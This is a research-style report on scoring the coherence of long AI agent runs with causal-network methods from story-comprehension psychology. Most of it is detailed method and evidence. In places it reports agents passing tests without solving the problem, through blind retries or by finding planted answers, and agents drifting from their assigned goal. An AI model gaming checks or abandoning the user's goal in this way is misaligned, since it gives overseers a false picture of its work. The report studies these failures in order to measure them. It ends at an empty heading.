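# Scoring Causal and Goal Coherence in Long AI Agent Runs with Methods from Story Comprehension Research

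## What does it mean for a long agent run to be coherent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it finishes, fails or runs out of budget. According to *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents that write software, such as Claude Code and Codex, now work this way for hours or even days.

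One question about a long agent run is whether its actions, which can number in the hundreds or thousands, together serve one goal. Psychologists who study how people understand stories have long asked much the same question about fictional characters. They have methods for scoring how closely a story's events are causally connected and how well a character's actions serve the character's goals. The same methods might work on the record of an agent's run.

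### Agents, steps and trajectories

*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and recovery in agents, puts the agent's working cycle into one line:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Here g is the goal, τ with its subscript is the record up to step t, and π is the agent's policy, which uses the goal and the record to assign a probability to each possible next action. The agent draws its next action from those probabilities.

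A step is one turn of this cycle. *TrajAudit* (2026), a paper on coding agent failures, divides each step into a thought (the reasoning the agent writes down), a response (a sentence or two about what it is doing), an action (the tool call) and an observation (what the tool returns). The full ordered record of one attempt is a trajectory, which engineers also call a run, trace or log. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "harness" for the software around the model that executes the tool calls and manages the record.

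The formula has no term for an intention that the model carries between steps outside the text, so the model has to find the goal in the text at every step. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report some direct evidence for this in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a model coding tasks with several sub-tasks and located an encoding of the next sub-goal in a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier text to the current position. On their account, the model frequently re-reads the goal from the task description, compares it with the progress it can see, and pursues what remains. If that is right, an agent keeps pursuing its goal only while the text it can read accurately describes the goal and the work so far.

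In a long run that text does not stay intact. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), written for developers who use Anthropic's models, explains that tool results, reasoning and user messages pile up until they fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the agent pauses, a language model summarizes the history, and the agent resumes with the summary in place of the history. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as a routine part of long runs. Harnesses trigger compaction well before the window is full, because models use very long contexts less well.

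In *RECAP* (2026), each compaction is a sharp break in the run. An appended instruction tells the model to write a handoff summary for "another agent" that will resume the task. Afterwards the context holds only the original task prompt, the new summary, and the most recent action with its observation. The previous summary is discarded too, so by step 900 an agent may know step 40 only through a summary of a summary.

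*CompactionRL* (2026) found that task success is sensitive to the quality of these summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The summarising model therefore writes a plan into the summary, and the agent that resumes cannot tell this plan from a fact that the environment established.

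### What a final score hides

Suppose four agents are each told to find and fix a bug that stops users from logging in. A test at the end checks whether login works. Agent A traces the fault to one line, corrects it and checks the result. Agent B doesn't know where the fault is and changes one line after another until the test passes. Agent C searches for the fault until the last step and never finds it. Agent D notices messy formatting halfway through, starts tidying the code, and never returns to the login problem. A and B both pass the test, and C and D both fail it, even though C failed because it lacked the skill and D failed because it changed its goal.

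This test is an outcome measure because it scores only the final result. Telling A from B, or C from D, requires a process measure, which scores the steps.

A fair number of real agents behave like B. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests. It merged several passing runs of each task into a map of known good routes, and scored every run against a map built from the others. It classed 10.7% of the passing runs as "Lucky Passes", which reached a working fix through blind retries, repeated breakage, missing checks or steps in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models, and some models moved five places when ranked by quality of process instead of pass rate. The 10.7% figure depends on a cut-off tuned on a pilot set. A Lucky Pass is untidy, but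 it can still pursue a single goal throughout, as Agent B did in trying to repair the login.

An agent can also pass because it found the correct answer instead of working it out. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, placed the correct answer where agents could come across it, and in matched runs put a wrong value in the same place. In one of their settings, scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct value there, so a good part of the success depended on which value was planted. Chen and colleagues argue that outcome scores become less informative as tasks get longer, because there are more ways to pass the final check without solving the problem.

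Process measures are difficult to use because somebody has to read the steps. Researchers often give this job to an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades another model's output or trajectory, which makes it practical to score thousands of runs. It is less clear whether the grades can be trusted. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which leading models were unreliable at finding and diagnosing failures in agents' logs.

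### Three senses of "coherent"

The word covers at least three properties of agents, and a run can have one without the others.

Local coherence means that each step follows from earlier ones. The monitoring company Splunk offers an LLM judge for roughly this property, called *Reasoning Coherence*. It scores an agent's reasoning 1 if the parts are consistent and support what comes next, and 0 if it finds contradictions, circular logic or unjustified jumps. Agent D might well earn a 1. It saw messy formatting, cleaned up a file, checked it and opened the next one, and none of these steps was odd. *Evaluating Long-Running Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues for judging whole trajectories because of runs like this, in which every action makes sense locally while beliefs go out of date and the reasons for the goal lapse without anyone reconfirming it.

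Global coherence means that the whole run serves one goal. Chen and colleagues define it as actions that stay consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". Because this representation can evolve, an agent stays coherent when it drops a plan that has failed, as a competent agent does. It also stays coherent when it moves abruptly to a different part of the code after an error message, as long as it is still working on the same repair. Global coherence fails when the agent departs during the run from the goal it received, which researchers call goal drift.

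Coherence between runs is a different matter again, because it concerns what happens when the same agent attempts the same task several times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, their outcome consistency is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

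averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. Three out of five gives 0.04. Zero out of five gives 1 again, because failing every time is consistent too. They also compared the paths, once by how often each type of action occurred and once by the order of the actions. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied a good deal in the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when".

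None of this directly measures an agent's goals. An agent that tidied the formatting on every attempt and never touched the login would score perfectly on consistency of outcomes and might score very well on consistency of paths. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent agent can still pursue goals at odds with what the user wants.

Confusing these senses of coherence affects arguments about AI risk. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They sampled each task at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the error into bias, which recurs in every sample, and variance, which changes between samples. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no common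 direction. Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took on SWE-bench, where they recorded which tests each attempt passed, and with the length of reasoning on other tasks. The results may differ for models from late 2026, which are well ahead of the 2025 models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family).

The researchers predict from this that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. The measure does not fully support this prediction, because an agent could settle on a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it for a thousand steps. Its errors across runs would then be nearly all variance, even though every run was globally coherent. Ruling this out requires examining the individual trajectories.

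### The log as a story

The proposal is to treat the trajectory as a story, with the agent as its protagonist, and score it as psychologists score stories. The best-known method comes from Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek, who in 1985 linked two events whenever the second would not have happened, in the circumstances, without the first. The links form a causal network, and readers better remember events with many links and judge them more important. Related methods record which goal each of a character's actions serves.

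A log contains what these methods need. It opens with a situation and a stated goal, then records attempts and their results. In the scoring, agent D's tidying would appear as a cluster of steps with many links to each other but no path to a repaired login. Agent C's steps would all link to the goal of finding the fault, even though they end in failure. A pass-or-fail test cannot distinguish the two runs, and neither can a judge that checks one step at a time.

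The main weakness of the analogy is that stories are written for other people to understand. A narrator tends to leave out events that don't matter, so a reader can assume that most of what remains is there for a reason. Nobody selects the events in a log, which includes every directory listing and every download that timed out. Gao and colleagues describe trajectories as long, free-form and often messy text, "not designed for human consumption". Steps without causal links may therefore be ordinary clutter in a log, whereas in a story they would be a sign that something is wrong. Motives can also be missing, since a log contains only the reasons the agent happened to write down.

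The parts of a log that read like narration, especially the agent's reasoning and compaction summaries, call for more suspicion than the rest. *Let It Go* describes a failure it calls narrative lock-in, in which an agent mistakes a fluent, self-consistent explanation for the truth, then uses it to plan and to interpret new evidence. The resulting log would read as an excellent story even if the explanation were wrong. Preliminary experiments reliably triggered this failure across eight kinds of task and four models.

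The Trabasso and van den Broek method has a track record with human readers, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have applied it to agent logs. Searches of preprints and the wider web found only related work, though they could have missed a study that uses different vocabulary.

The closest existing work is probably the framework of Vineis and colleagues, which turns a log into a structured report and then into a short narrative for lay users. It breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent behaves as if a requirement were settled, and whether the evidence that it is settled comes from the agent's own text, the environment, or neither. This shows when an agent acts on something it never established, but not which events caused which.

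Other projects use ideas from narrative research for different purposes. *Memory Matters More* (2026) organises an agent's memory using event segmentation theory, an account of how people divide continuous experience into episodes. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) lists goal persistence among five conditions for an AI system to remain the same conversation partner over time, but offers a conceptual framework without a test protocol. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) checks the consistency of agents that run interactive stories, where the story is the agent's output rather than a record of its work.

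Story psychology already informs research on how language models process stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of that field, cites Trabasso and van den Broek. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) also cites them. It compared summaries of 150 novels by human writers and by nine models, matching each sentence to the chapters it described. The models' summaries focused more on the ends of the books than the human summaries did. A model with the same bias would be poorly suited to judging agent logs, because the goal comes at the beginning.

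de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, a team that includes educational psychologists, tested whether models notice when a story stops making sense. Models were more sensitive to a breach of the setting, such as rain in the desert, than to a character who acts against an established trait, like the vegetarian of the title. Reasoning models did not make the weakness go away. An agent that abandons its goal resembles Mary with her cheeseburger far more than it resembles rain in the desert, so the incoherence that matters most in a log may be the kind that models are worse at seeing.

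## How do psychologists score the causal links in a story?

The method Trabasso and van den Broek published in 1985 grew out of a simpler idea, the causal chain. In 1975 Roger Schank, a pioneer of computer programs that process stories, described how one event in a story leads to another. In 1980 John Black and Gordon Bower used such chains, which treated events outside them as dead ends, to predict what readers would remember.

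Cevasco and Buralli (2023) point out in *Construction of coherence in the comprehension of narratives* that the chain model offered no explicit test for whether one event caused another and gave each statement only one causal connection. Trabasso, Secco and van den Broek replaced the chain with a network in 1984, and Trabasso followed with two papers in 1985, one with Sperry and one with van den Broek. Researchers still score stories in much the same way. They divide the text into units, test pairs of units for a causal link, label each link by type, draw the network and count.

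### Units, tests and types

*Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts* (Fletcher and Bloom, 1988) includes a short story, "The Farmer and the Donkey", that illustrates the method well. A farmer wants to get a stubborn donkey into his barn and hopes that his dog's barking will scare it inside, but the dog won't bark. He asks his cat to scratch the dog, but the cat refuses. So he drops a stone on the cat's tail, the angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks, and the donkey bolts into the barn.

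Fletcher and Bloom divide this text into 19 states, each reporting an event or a condition. A state always ends at the end of a sentence. It can also end between two clauses within a sentence, but only if the clauses have different causes or different effects. A coder therefore needs some idea of the causal links to divide the text, before drawing any of them.

Psychologists count two events in a story as causally linked if the second would not have happened without the first. This test, which they call necessity in the circumstances, comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. *Time and Narrative*, a study of storytelling by children with autism, shortens it to "if not A, then not B" and counts a link whether A is a cause of B or a condition for it.

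The words "in the circumstances" limit the test to this particular story. Cats scratch dogs for many reasons, so anger is not necessary for scratching in general. The coder keeps everything else in the story the same, removes the cat's anger, and asks whether the cat would still have scratched the dog. Mackie calls this fixed background the causal field. Bloom, Fletcher and colleagues (1990), in *An on-line assessment of causal reasoning during comprehension*, use the same term for what the opening of a story sets up.

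Besides being necessary, a cause must come before its effect and still be operative when the effect occurs, as Cevasco and Buralli explain. A goal, for example, is operative while the character is still trying to reach it. In *Different kinds of causality in event cognition*, Parra and Radvansky (2026) use a later version of the method by van den Broek, which adds sufficiency as a fourth criterion.

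van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000), in *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing*, separate necessity from sufficiency with a small example. Jimmy walks through a doorway. That is sufficient for his being outside the room, because the one makes the other all but certain. It is necessary for his slamming the door behind him, but not sufficient, since he could have done many other things. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for his adjusting his collar.

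Coders can interpret sufficiency very loosely. In one story from their materials, a mother collects her children from school, and Parra and Radvansky count the children's presence there as "sufficient to allow" the collection. On that reading, almost any necessary condition is also sufficient, so the fourth criterion excludes very little.

Each link that passes gets one of four labels. A motivational link runs from a goal to an action or subgoal that serves it, as when the farmer's plan to anger the cat leads him to drop the stone. A psychological link runs from an event to a reaction in someone's mind, such as the cat's anger. A physical link runs from an event to a change in the physical world, as when a dropped glass breaks. An enabling link runs from an event to something it makes possible without bringing it about. For example, the farmer has to pick up the stone before he can drop it.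 Fletcher and Bloom treat all four as causal, so the label doesn't affect the count.

### Scoring "The Farmer and the Donkey"

In state 7 the farmer asks the cat to scratch the dog, and in state 10 the cat refuses. She could not have refused if he had not asked. The request also comes first and still stands when she refuses, so the pair counts as a causal link. The request enables the refusal, because it makes a refusal possible without making it likely.

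The stone landing on the cat's tail (state 13) and her anger (state 14) also pass the test, because nothing else in the story would have angered her at that moment. The link between them is psychological.

The farmer's belief that barking would frighten the donkey (state 4) does not count as a cause of the dog's laziness (state 5), because the dog would have been just as lazy if the farmer had not believed this.

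State 9, in which the farmer's luck is bad again, has no links. It doesn't cause the cat's refusal in state 10, because it is only the narrator's comment on that refusal. The refusal doesn't cause state 9 either, even though the farmer's luck would not have been bad if the cat had agreed. The two states describe the same event, and an event does not cause itself.

Fletcher and Bloom report the link from 7 to 10 and identify the story's four goals as states 2, 3, 7 and 11. The other links in the table below were drawn for this report to illustrate the test, and another coder might draw some of them differently. An action has a link from the goal it serves most directly, but not from every goal above it. Each goal also has a link to the state that fulfils it, even when other states come between them. Bloom and colleagues support such links by citing the argument that an outcome lacks a sufficient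 explanation without the goal behind it.

| State | What happens | Direct causes | Links in and out | On the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a farmer | none | 1 | yes |
| 2 | He wants the donkey in the barn | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | He wants his dog to bark | 2, 4 | 5 | yes |
| 4 | He believes barking would scare the donkey inside | none | 1 | no |
| 5 | The dog is lazy | none | 1 | no |
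| 6 | The dog won't bark | 3, 5 | 3 | yes |
| 7 | He asks the cat to scratch the dog | 3, 6, 8 | 6 | yes |
| 8 | He believes a scratch would make the dog bark | none | 1 | no |
| 9 | His luck is bad again | none | 0 | no |
| 10 | The cat refuses | 7 | 2 | yes |
| 11 | He plans to anger the cat so that she scratches | 7, 10 | 5 | yes |
| 12 | He picks up a stone | 11 | 2 | yes |
| 13 | He drops it on her tail | 11, 12 | 3 | yes |
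| 14 | The cat gets angry | 11, 13 | 3 | yes |
| 15 | She scratches the dog | 7, 14 | 3 | yes |
| 16 | The dog barks | 3, 15 | 3 | yes |
| 17 | The barking terrifies the donkey | 16 | 3 | yes |
| 18 | The donkey jumps into the barn | 2, 17 | 3 | yes |
| 19 | It stays there for days | 17, 18 | 2 | no |

This coding has 25 links and is probably close to Fletcher and Bloom's. After each of the first nine sentences, the chain so far ends at the same state that their tables imply they used: 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 16.

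Bloom and colleagues used this story and seven others, and found that between 36% and 53% of the causal links in those texts joined clauses that were not next to each other. The figure here is 40%, which is within that range. Without the four links from goals to their fulfilment it would be 29%, which is below the range, so the original coders probably drew some links of that kind.

### What a network adds to a chain

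A chain joins each event only to the next, so a story coded as a chain of n events can have at most n − 1 links. "Danny's New Bike", another story that Bloom and colleagues coded, has 21 clauses and 33 links. One important link joins clause 4, about buying the bike, to clause 20, where Danny finally buys it. Across the eight texts, an average of 48% of links joined clauses that were not neighbours, and a chain would miss all of these. Readers seem to remember these longer links too, since the results of the priming experiments in Lorch's *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* fit a network better than a linear chain.

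A network also lets an event have several causes. The farmer turns to the cat because he wants the dog to bark, because the dog has refused, and because he thinks a scratch would work. A model with one connection per statement could include only one of these causes.

The arrows can run against the order of the text, because a cause only has to come before its effect in the events of the story. In Danny's story, clause 1 gives his wish for the bike, and clause 2 says he saw it in a shop window. Seeing it caused the wish, so the arrow runs from clause 2 back to clause 1.

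Coders mostly record direct links only, and this choice strongly affects the counts. Many people think of causation as transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. If coders added every link that follows by this rule, the donkey story would go from 25 links to 141, out of 171 possible pairs. The counts would then be of little use for comparing states, because 11 of the 19 would tie at 17 links each, and picking up the stone would look as important as asking the cat.

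Transitivity can also produce nonsense, because every step in a chain can pass the necessity test while the first and last events, tested as a pair, fail it. The dog's refusal to bark led the farmer to ask the cat, the cat's refusal led him to anger her, her anger led to the scratch, and the scratch made the dog bark. By transitivity, the dog barked because it had refused to bark. But the refusal was not necessary for the bark, since a dog that had not refused would have barked straight away. Readers rate the causal relation between two clauses as weaker the more links separate them.

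### From the network to numbers

Let L_ij be 1 if the coder has drawn an arrow from event i to event j, and 0 otherwise. The causal connectivity of event i is the number of arrows going out of it plus the number coming in:

$$c_i = \sum_{j} \left( L_{ij} + L_{ji} \right)$$

*The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text* (O'Brien and Myers, 1987) uses the same count, along with the length of the shortest path between an event and the top or bottom of the network. In the donkey story, the request to the cat scores highest, with three arrows in and three out, compared with an average of 2.6. In the stories that Parra and Radvansky analysed, sentences had 0 to 11 links, with an average of 3.2. Parra and Radvansky also split the total into causes and consequences, because an event with five causes and no effects plays a very different part from one with no causes and five effects.

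Chain membership is a yes-or-no score:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if event } i \text{ lies on a path of arrows from the opening to the final outcome} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The opening and the outcome both count as members if such a path exists. Averaging over all n events gives the share of events on the chain:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

With the donkey's jump as the final outcome, 14 of the 19 states are on the chain, so S is 0.74. The farmer's two beliefs and the dog's laziness help cause later events, but they are off the chain because no path from the opening reaches them. The bad luck is off the chain because it has no links, and the donkey's long stay is off because it comes after the outcome.

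These exclusions depend on debatable definitions. A coder who treated the long stay as the outcome would get 0.79. The older chain model, as Cevasco and Buralli describe it, includes any event that has a cause or a consequence, which raises the share to 0.95. Two stories' shares can be meaningfully compared only if the coders have fixed these rules beforehand.

Whether an AI agent looks coherent could depend on which outcome the coder chooses. In the login example, agent D's tidying is not on any causal chain that ends in a repaired login. But if the coder treats the tidy code as the final outcome, much of the tidying is on the chain and D looks coherent. The network shows which events led to which, but someone still has to decide what result the run should have produced.

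### Where the test runs into trouble

Every event depends on a huge number of conditions. The donkey could not have jumped into the barn if the door had been shut, or if someone had tied the donkey to a post. In *Toward a Useful Concept of Causality for Lexical Semantics*, Hobbs calls the complete set of necessary events and conditions a "causal complex", and keeps the word "cause" for the looser notion people use in everyday reasoning. Mackie's test does not make this distinction, because any member of the complex can pass it.

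Coders limit the number of conditions they test by considering only those the text mentions. They don't score the barn door because the story never mentions it. State 1 establishes that the farmer exists, so they test his existence, and it passes as a condition for his wanting anything. The scores therefore depend partly on which conditions the storyteller mentioned.

Some researchers deal with this by telling raters to leave out mere conditions. For *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory*, raters listed only pairs in which one event directly and strongly caused another. Under this rule, if someone pushed you down the stairs and you broke your leg, the push caused the injury, but waking up that morning did not. Waking up could easily pass the necessity test, since you would not have been on the stairs if you had stayed in bed. Raters with these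 instructions would probably drop some of the donkey story's enabling links, such as the one from picking up the stone to dropping it. Two laboratories can therefore both report coding a story's causal network but count different kinds of links.

The simple test makes the opposite error when an event is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. The test then rejects something that plainly was a cause. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses a house in the path of two fires. Fire A burns it down, but fire B would have done so anyway. The house would have burned without A, so the test does not count A as a cause.

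To fix this, they ask whether what happens to the house would depend on A if B were removed. But by the same reasoning, it would depend on B if A were removed, even though B never touched the house. So they allow only imagined changes that do not interfere with the causal process actually under way. This requires much more formal analysis than a coder with a printed story normally does.

Short experimental stories seldom contain backup causes, which may be why the simple test has worked well enough for psychologists. Backup causes would be common in an agent's log. Suppose an agent reads the same error message in two files and then repairs the fault. The repair would still happen if either reading were removed, so neither counts as a cause under the simple test, even though the agent needed at least one of them to make the repair.

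Coders use their knowledge of the world in nearly every judgement. In the donkey story, the farmer wants the dog to bark and the dog refuses, so the coder infers that the farmer told it to bark. The coder also supplies the unstated fact that stones hurt cats. This does no harm with barnyard matters, because nearly everyone knows the same things about them. It would be more of a problem in a specialised field, where a coder might not know whether changing one setting could have affected a test several steps later.

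### How well do coders agree?

If the links depend on judgement, it matters whether two people draw the same ones. The clearest agreement figures come from van den Broek and colleagues. Students wrote 480 one-sentence continuations of a story, and two judges used Trabasso and Sperry's criteria to compare each one with the sentence just before it. The judges agreed 91% of the time on whether the two sentences had a causal link, 98% on whether the new sentence was a cause or a consequence of the earlier one, and 90% on whether the link involved necessity, sufficiency or both.

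These numbers make the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. A causal link existed in 86% of the cases, so two judges who said "yes" at that rate without reading anything would agree about 76% of the time. If the 91% is a plain percentage, the agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is respectable but well below what we would expect from interchangeable judges. The 98% is even less informative, because nearly all the linked continuations were consequences and guessing alone would give about 97.6%.

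Other studies give less information about agreement on links. In *Causal Reasoning in the Construction of a Propositional Textbase*, Fletcher and Bloom (1987) each coded the links independently and then settled their differences by discussion, but they don't report how often they had differed. The 95% agreement in that paper and the 96% in their 1988 paper are for scoring what readers recalled. Van den Broek, one of the method's inventors, also helped with the causal analysis of the 1988 stories, so those networks are weak evidence that an outsider would draw the same links. In the interactive narrative study, one of the two stories had only one rater for each version of the plot, so agreement can't be measured for that story.

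The least encouraging result comes from films, whose events are longer and messier than the clauses of a laboratory story. In *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, Lee and Chen (2022) had several coders identify causes and effects among film events, then scored how central each event was in the network of causal links. The scores from different coders correlated at only 0.34 on average, compared with 0.52 for scores based on similarity of meaning between events. Causal links were also sparse and mostly joined neighbouring events, so one extra link could change an event's score a lot.

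The two results differ in large part because the tasks did. Van den Broek's judges looked at one pair of adjacent sentences at a time, while someone who codes a whole story has to find the links among all its possible pairs, most of which have none. In the donkey story, two coders who each drew 25 links at random would still agree on about 75% of the 171 pairs, because both would leave most of them blank. A useful measure of agreement on a whole network therefore has to focus on the links that at least one coder drew. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the length of the text, and a run of 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs.

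## What evidence shows that the causal scores measure something real?

The main evidence that causal scores measure more than the coder's opinion of a story is that they predict what other people, who see the story but not the network, will remember of it. As Fletcher and Bloom summarise, Trabasso, van den Broek and colleagues reported in 1984 and 1985 that readers recall an event better the more causal links it has, in either direction, and also if it is on the causal chain from the opening to the outcome.

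Lee and Chen report in their review that causal connectivity also predicts how important readers think a statement is and what they take to be the gist of the story. To measure importance, van den Broek and Trabasso (1986), in *Causal networks versus goal hierarchies in summarizing text*, looked at which statements readers included in a summary.

Children may need years to grasp how a story's episodes are connected. *The Achievement of Global Coherence through Local Causal Inferences in Narrative Comprehension* describes a study in which 757 pupils from third to twelfth grade rated the importance of each statement in one of two stories. The stories had nearly the same content, but one nested its episodes inside each other and the other put them in sequence, which changed the causal network. Pupils understood the relations within an episode at a younger age than those between episodes.

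### How much of recall do the scores explain?

Fletcher and Bloom gave 48 psychology students eight ten-sentence stories, including "The Farmer and the Donkey". The students read each story once at their normal speed, then wrote down all they could remember of the middle four, with only the titles as cues. The other four stories were fillers. Fletcher and Bloom swapped the two sets for half the students, so 24 students recalled each story.

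Two raters scored recall by proposition, a unit of meaning usually smaller than a clause. The donkey story has 49 of them. Fletcher and Bloom then tested how well each score predicted the share of students who recalled a proposition. Chain membership alone explained 24% of the variance in recall between propositions, and the number of causal links explained 22%. Shared referents, the number of other propositions that mention the same person or thing, explained only 2%.

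The two causal scores mostly overlap, because events on the chain tend to have many links. Together with shared referents, they explained 27% of the variance in memory. Of this, 5 percentage points came only from chain membership and 2 only from the number of links. The 24% figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 with memory, which is a solid result for a score that ignores how vivid, funny or surprising an event is. All three measures together still leave nearly three quarters of the variance unexplained, even though averaging over 24 students reduced the effect of individual differences.

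### What readers keep in mind

A coder can look back at any part of the story, but a reader goes through it once and can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory. The reader can notice a causal link only when the cause and the effect are in mind together, so Fletcher and Bloom compared three rules for what a reader might keep in mind from one sentence to the next.

The leading-edge rule, the oldest, comes from a 1978 model by Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk and ignores causes. It arranges ideas in levels beneath the main topic, according to the people and things they share, and keeps the top idea and the most recent ones below it. The current-state rule keeps the most recent state on the causal chain that has a cause but no effect yet. A third rule keeps both this state and the character's most immediate goal.

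In the donkey story, the cat refuses the farmer's request. A reader who followed the current-state rule would still have the request in mind and would connect the refusal to it, while a reader who followed the leading-edge rule would still be holding the lazy dog in mind and would miss the connection.

Each rule also predicts recall. If a proposition that stays in mind for one sentence has probability p of being recalled, one that stays for k sentences should have probability

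$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Fletcher and Bloom combined this estimate with the number of causal links and shared referents that each rule would let a reader notice.

| What the reader keeps in mind | Causal links the reader can detect | Variance in recall explained |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic and recent related ideas (leading edge) | 43% | 21% |
| Latest state on the causal chain | 61% | 31% |
| Latest state on the chain, plus the current goal | 70% | 27% |

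A control rule kept the same number of propositions as the current-state rule but picked them at random. It explained 18%, so the leading-edge rule was barely better than chance. All of that 18% came from links within single sentences, which a reader can detect whatever else is in mind.

The current-state rule best predicted what readers remembered, although they would detect the most links by also keeping the goal in mind. Fletcher and Bloom suggest that readers concentrate on local coherence because holding on to the goal as well takes too much effort. The gap between 31% and 27% is small, but Bloom and colleagues found the same preference in reading times. They showed 25 students the same stories one word at a time. Each causal link from a clause to the state held in short-term memory under the current-state rule added 58 milliseconds per word, on top of an average of 247. Links to anything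 outside short-term memory made no difference. Adding the goal to the rule made the fit worse for 23 of the 25 students.

Readers don't lose track of goals altogether, though. The students slowed down at the end of a sentence in which a character achieved a goal that had dropped out of short-term memory, and slowed more if the goal was further back along the causal links. Bloom and colleagues take this as a sign that readers were retrieving the goal from long-term memory.

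The students in this experiment also recalled the stories. The current-state rule explained 16% of the variance in recall between clauses, compared with 24% when the researchers reanalysed the 1988 data in the same way. They suspect that the word-by-word display disrupted normal reading. The rule also predicted recall of some clauses poorly. All 25 students recalled that Danny bought the bike, but only one recalled that he knew he would have to find a job, even though this clause connects his determination to get the money with his call to the newspaper.

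After Fletcher and Bloom accounted for the links that the current-state rule lets a reader notice, scores from the full network added only 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Links that readers miss seem to have little effect on what they remember. This is awkward for anyone who wants to score agents, because a mistake at step 40 of a run can cause a failure at step 900 whether or not anyone notices the connection.

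### How quickly readers find an event in memory

If readers store a story as a causal network, they should recall some events faster than others. O'Brien and Myers tested this with 16 passages, each containing one target word near the beginning and another further on. In one passage, Cathy goes Christmas shopping, finds a doll for her daughter and later buys a pie at a bakery. Forty students read the passages, and a computer timed their one-word spoken answers to questions such as what Cathy bought at the bakery.

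The students took an average of 1,937 milliseconds to produce the early word and 1,945 to produce the late one, so position in the text made no difference. But they tended to find a word faster when the path of causal links to it from the opening of the passage was shorter. Five measures from the causal network explained 80% of the variance in the time differences between the two words, while six other measures, including word length, word frequency and rated importance, explained 22%. When another 40 students counted backwards before each question, to clear their short-term memory, the figures were 81% and 39%.

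The 80% figure overstates the fit because the analysis had only 16 data points, one per passage. With so few points, five measures unrelated to the times would explain about a third of the variance by chance, and correcting for this lowers the figure to about 70%. By the same reasoning, the six other measures did no better than chance in either experiment. Both experiments used the same passages, so the second shows that the result holds for new readers but doesn't test whether it holds for new texts.

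The number of links, or connectivity, is the more familiar score, but it did not significantly predict these retrieval times. When O'Brien and Myers reanalysed older data on the same passages, however, it explained 37% of the variance in rated importance and about the same share of the variance in how long readers took over a final sentence that referred back to one of the words. Path length and connectivity are both causal scores, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

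Priming experiments test the links more directly, by checking whether a reminder of one event speeds up recognition of another. In three experiments by van den Broek and Lorch, people read short stories, saw a reminder, and then had to decide quickly whether an event had occurred in the story. They recognised the event faster after a reminder of a causally related event than after a reminder of an unrelated event or of the story in general. This held even when the related events were not adjacent in the text, which a linear chain cannot explain.

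### Films and stories that readers control

Short laboratory texts might exaggerate the importance of causal links, since their writers leave out almost everything else. In *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, Lee and Chen had 15 people watch ten short films in a brain scanner and then retell the plots aloud. They measured each event's causal centrality by adding up the strength of its causal links, where a link's strength is the share of coders who reported it. Across 204 events, causal centrality correlated at 0.29 with the share of viewers who recalled an event. An online experiment with 393 people and ten new films replicated the result.

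A correlation of 0.29 explains about 8% of the variance, roughly a third of what the causal scores explained in Fletcher and Bloom's stories. Much of the drop may come from the coding, because individual coders agreed poorly about these films and film events are much larger units than propositions. Still, a log is probably closer to a film than to a ten-sentence story in its amount of incidental material, so 8% may be the better guide to how the scores would perform outside the laboratory.

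*Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* comes closer to an agent's situation, because some of its participants decided what happened next. All participants read choose-your-own-adventure stories. One group's choices determined the plot. A second group made choices that the story followed only by coincidence, and a third made no choices. The second and third groups read plots that members of the first group had created. Causal centrality predicted recall in all three groups, with no significant difference in strength between them.

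Causal connections therefore seem to affect memory in much the same way whether people control events or only read about them. But the researchers compared the scores with what participants remembered afterwards, and didn't test whether a participant's choices served a consistent goal.

### Evidence against a special role for causal links

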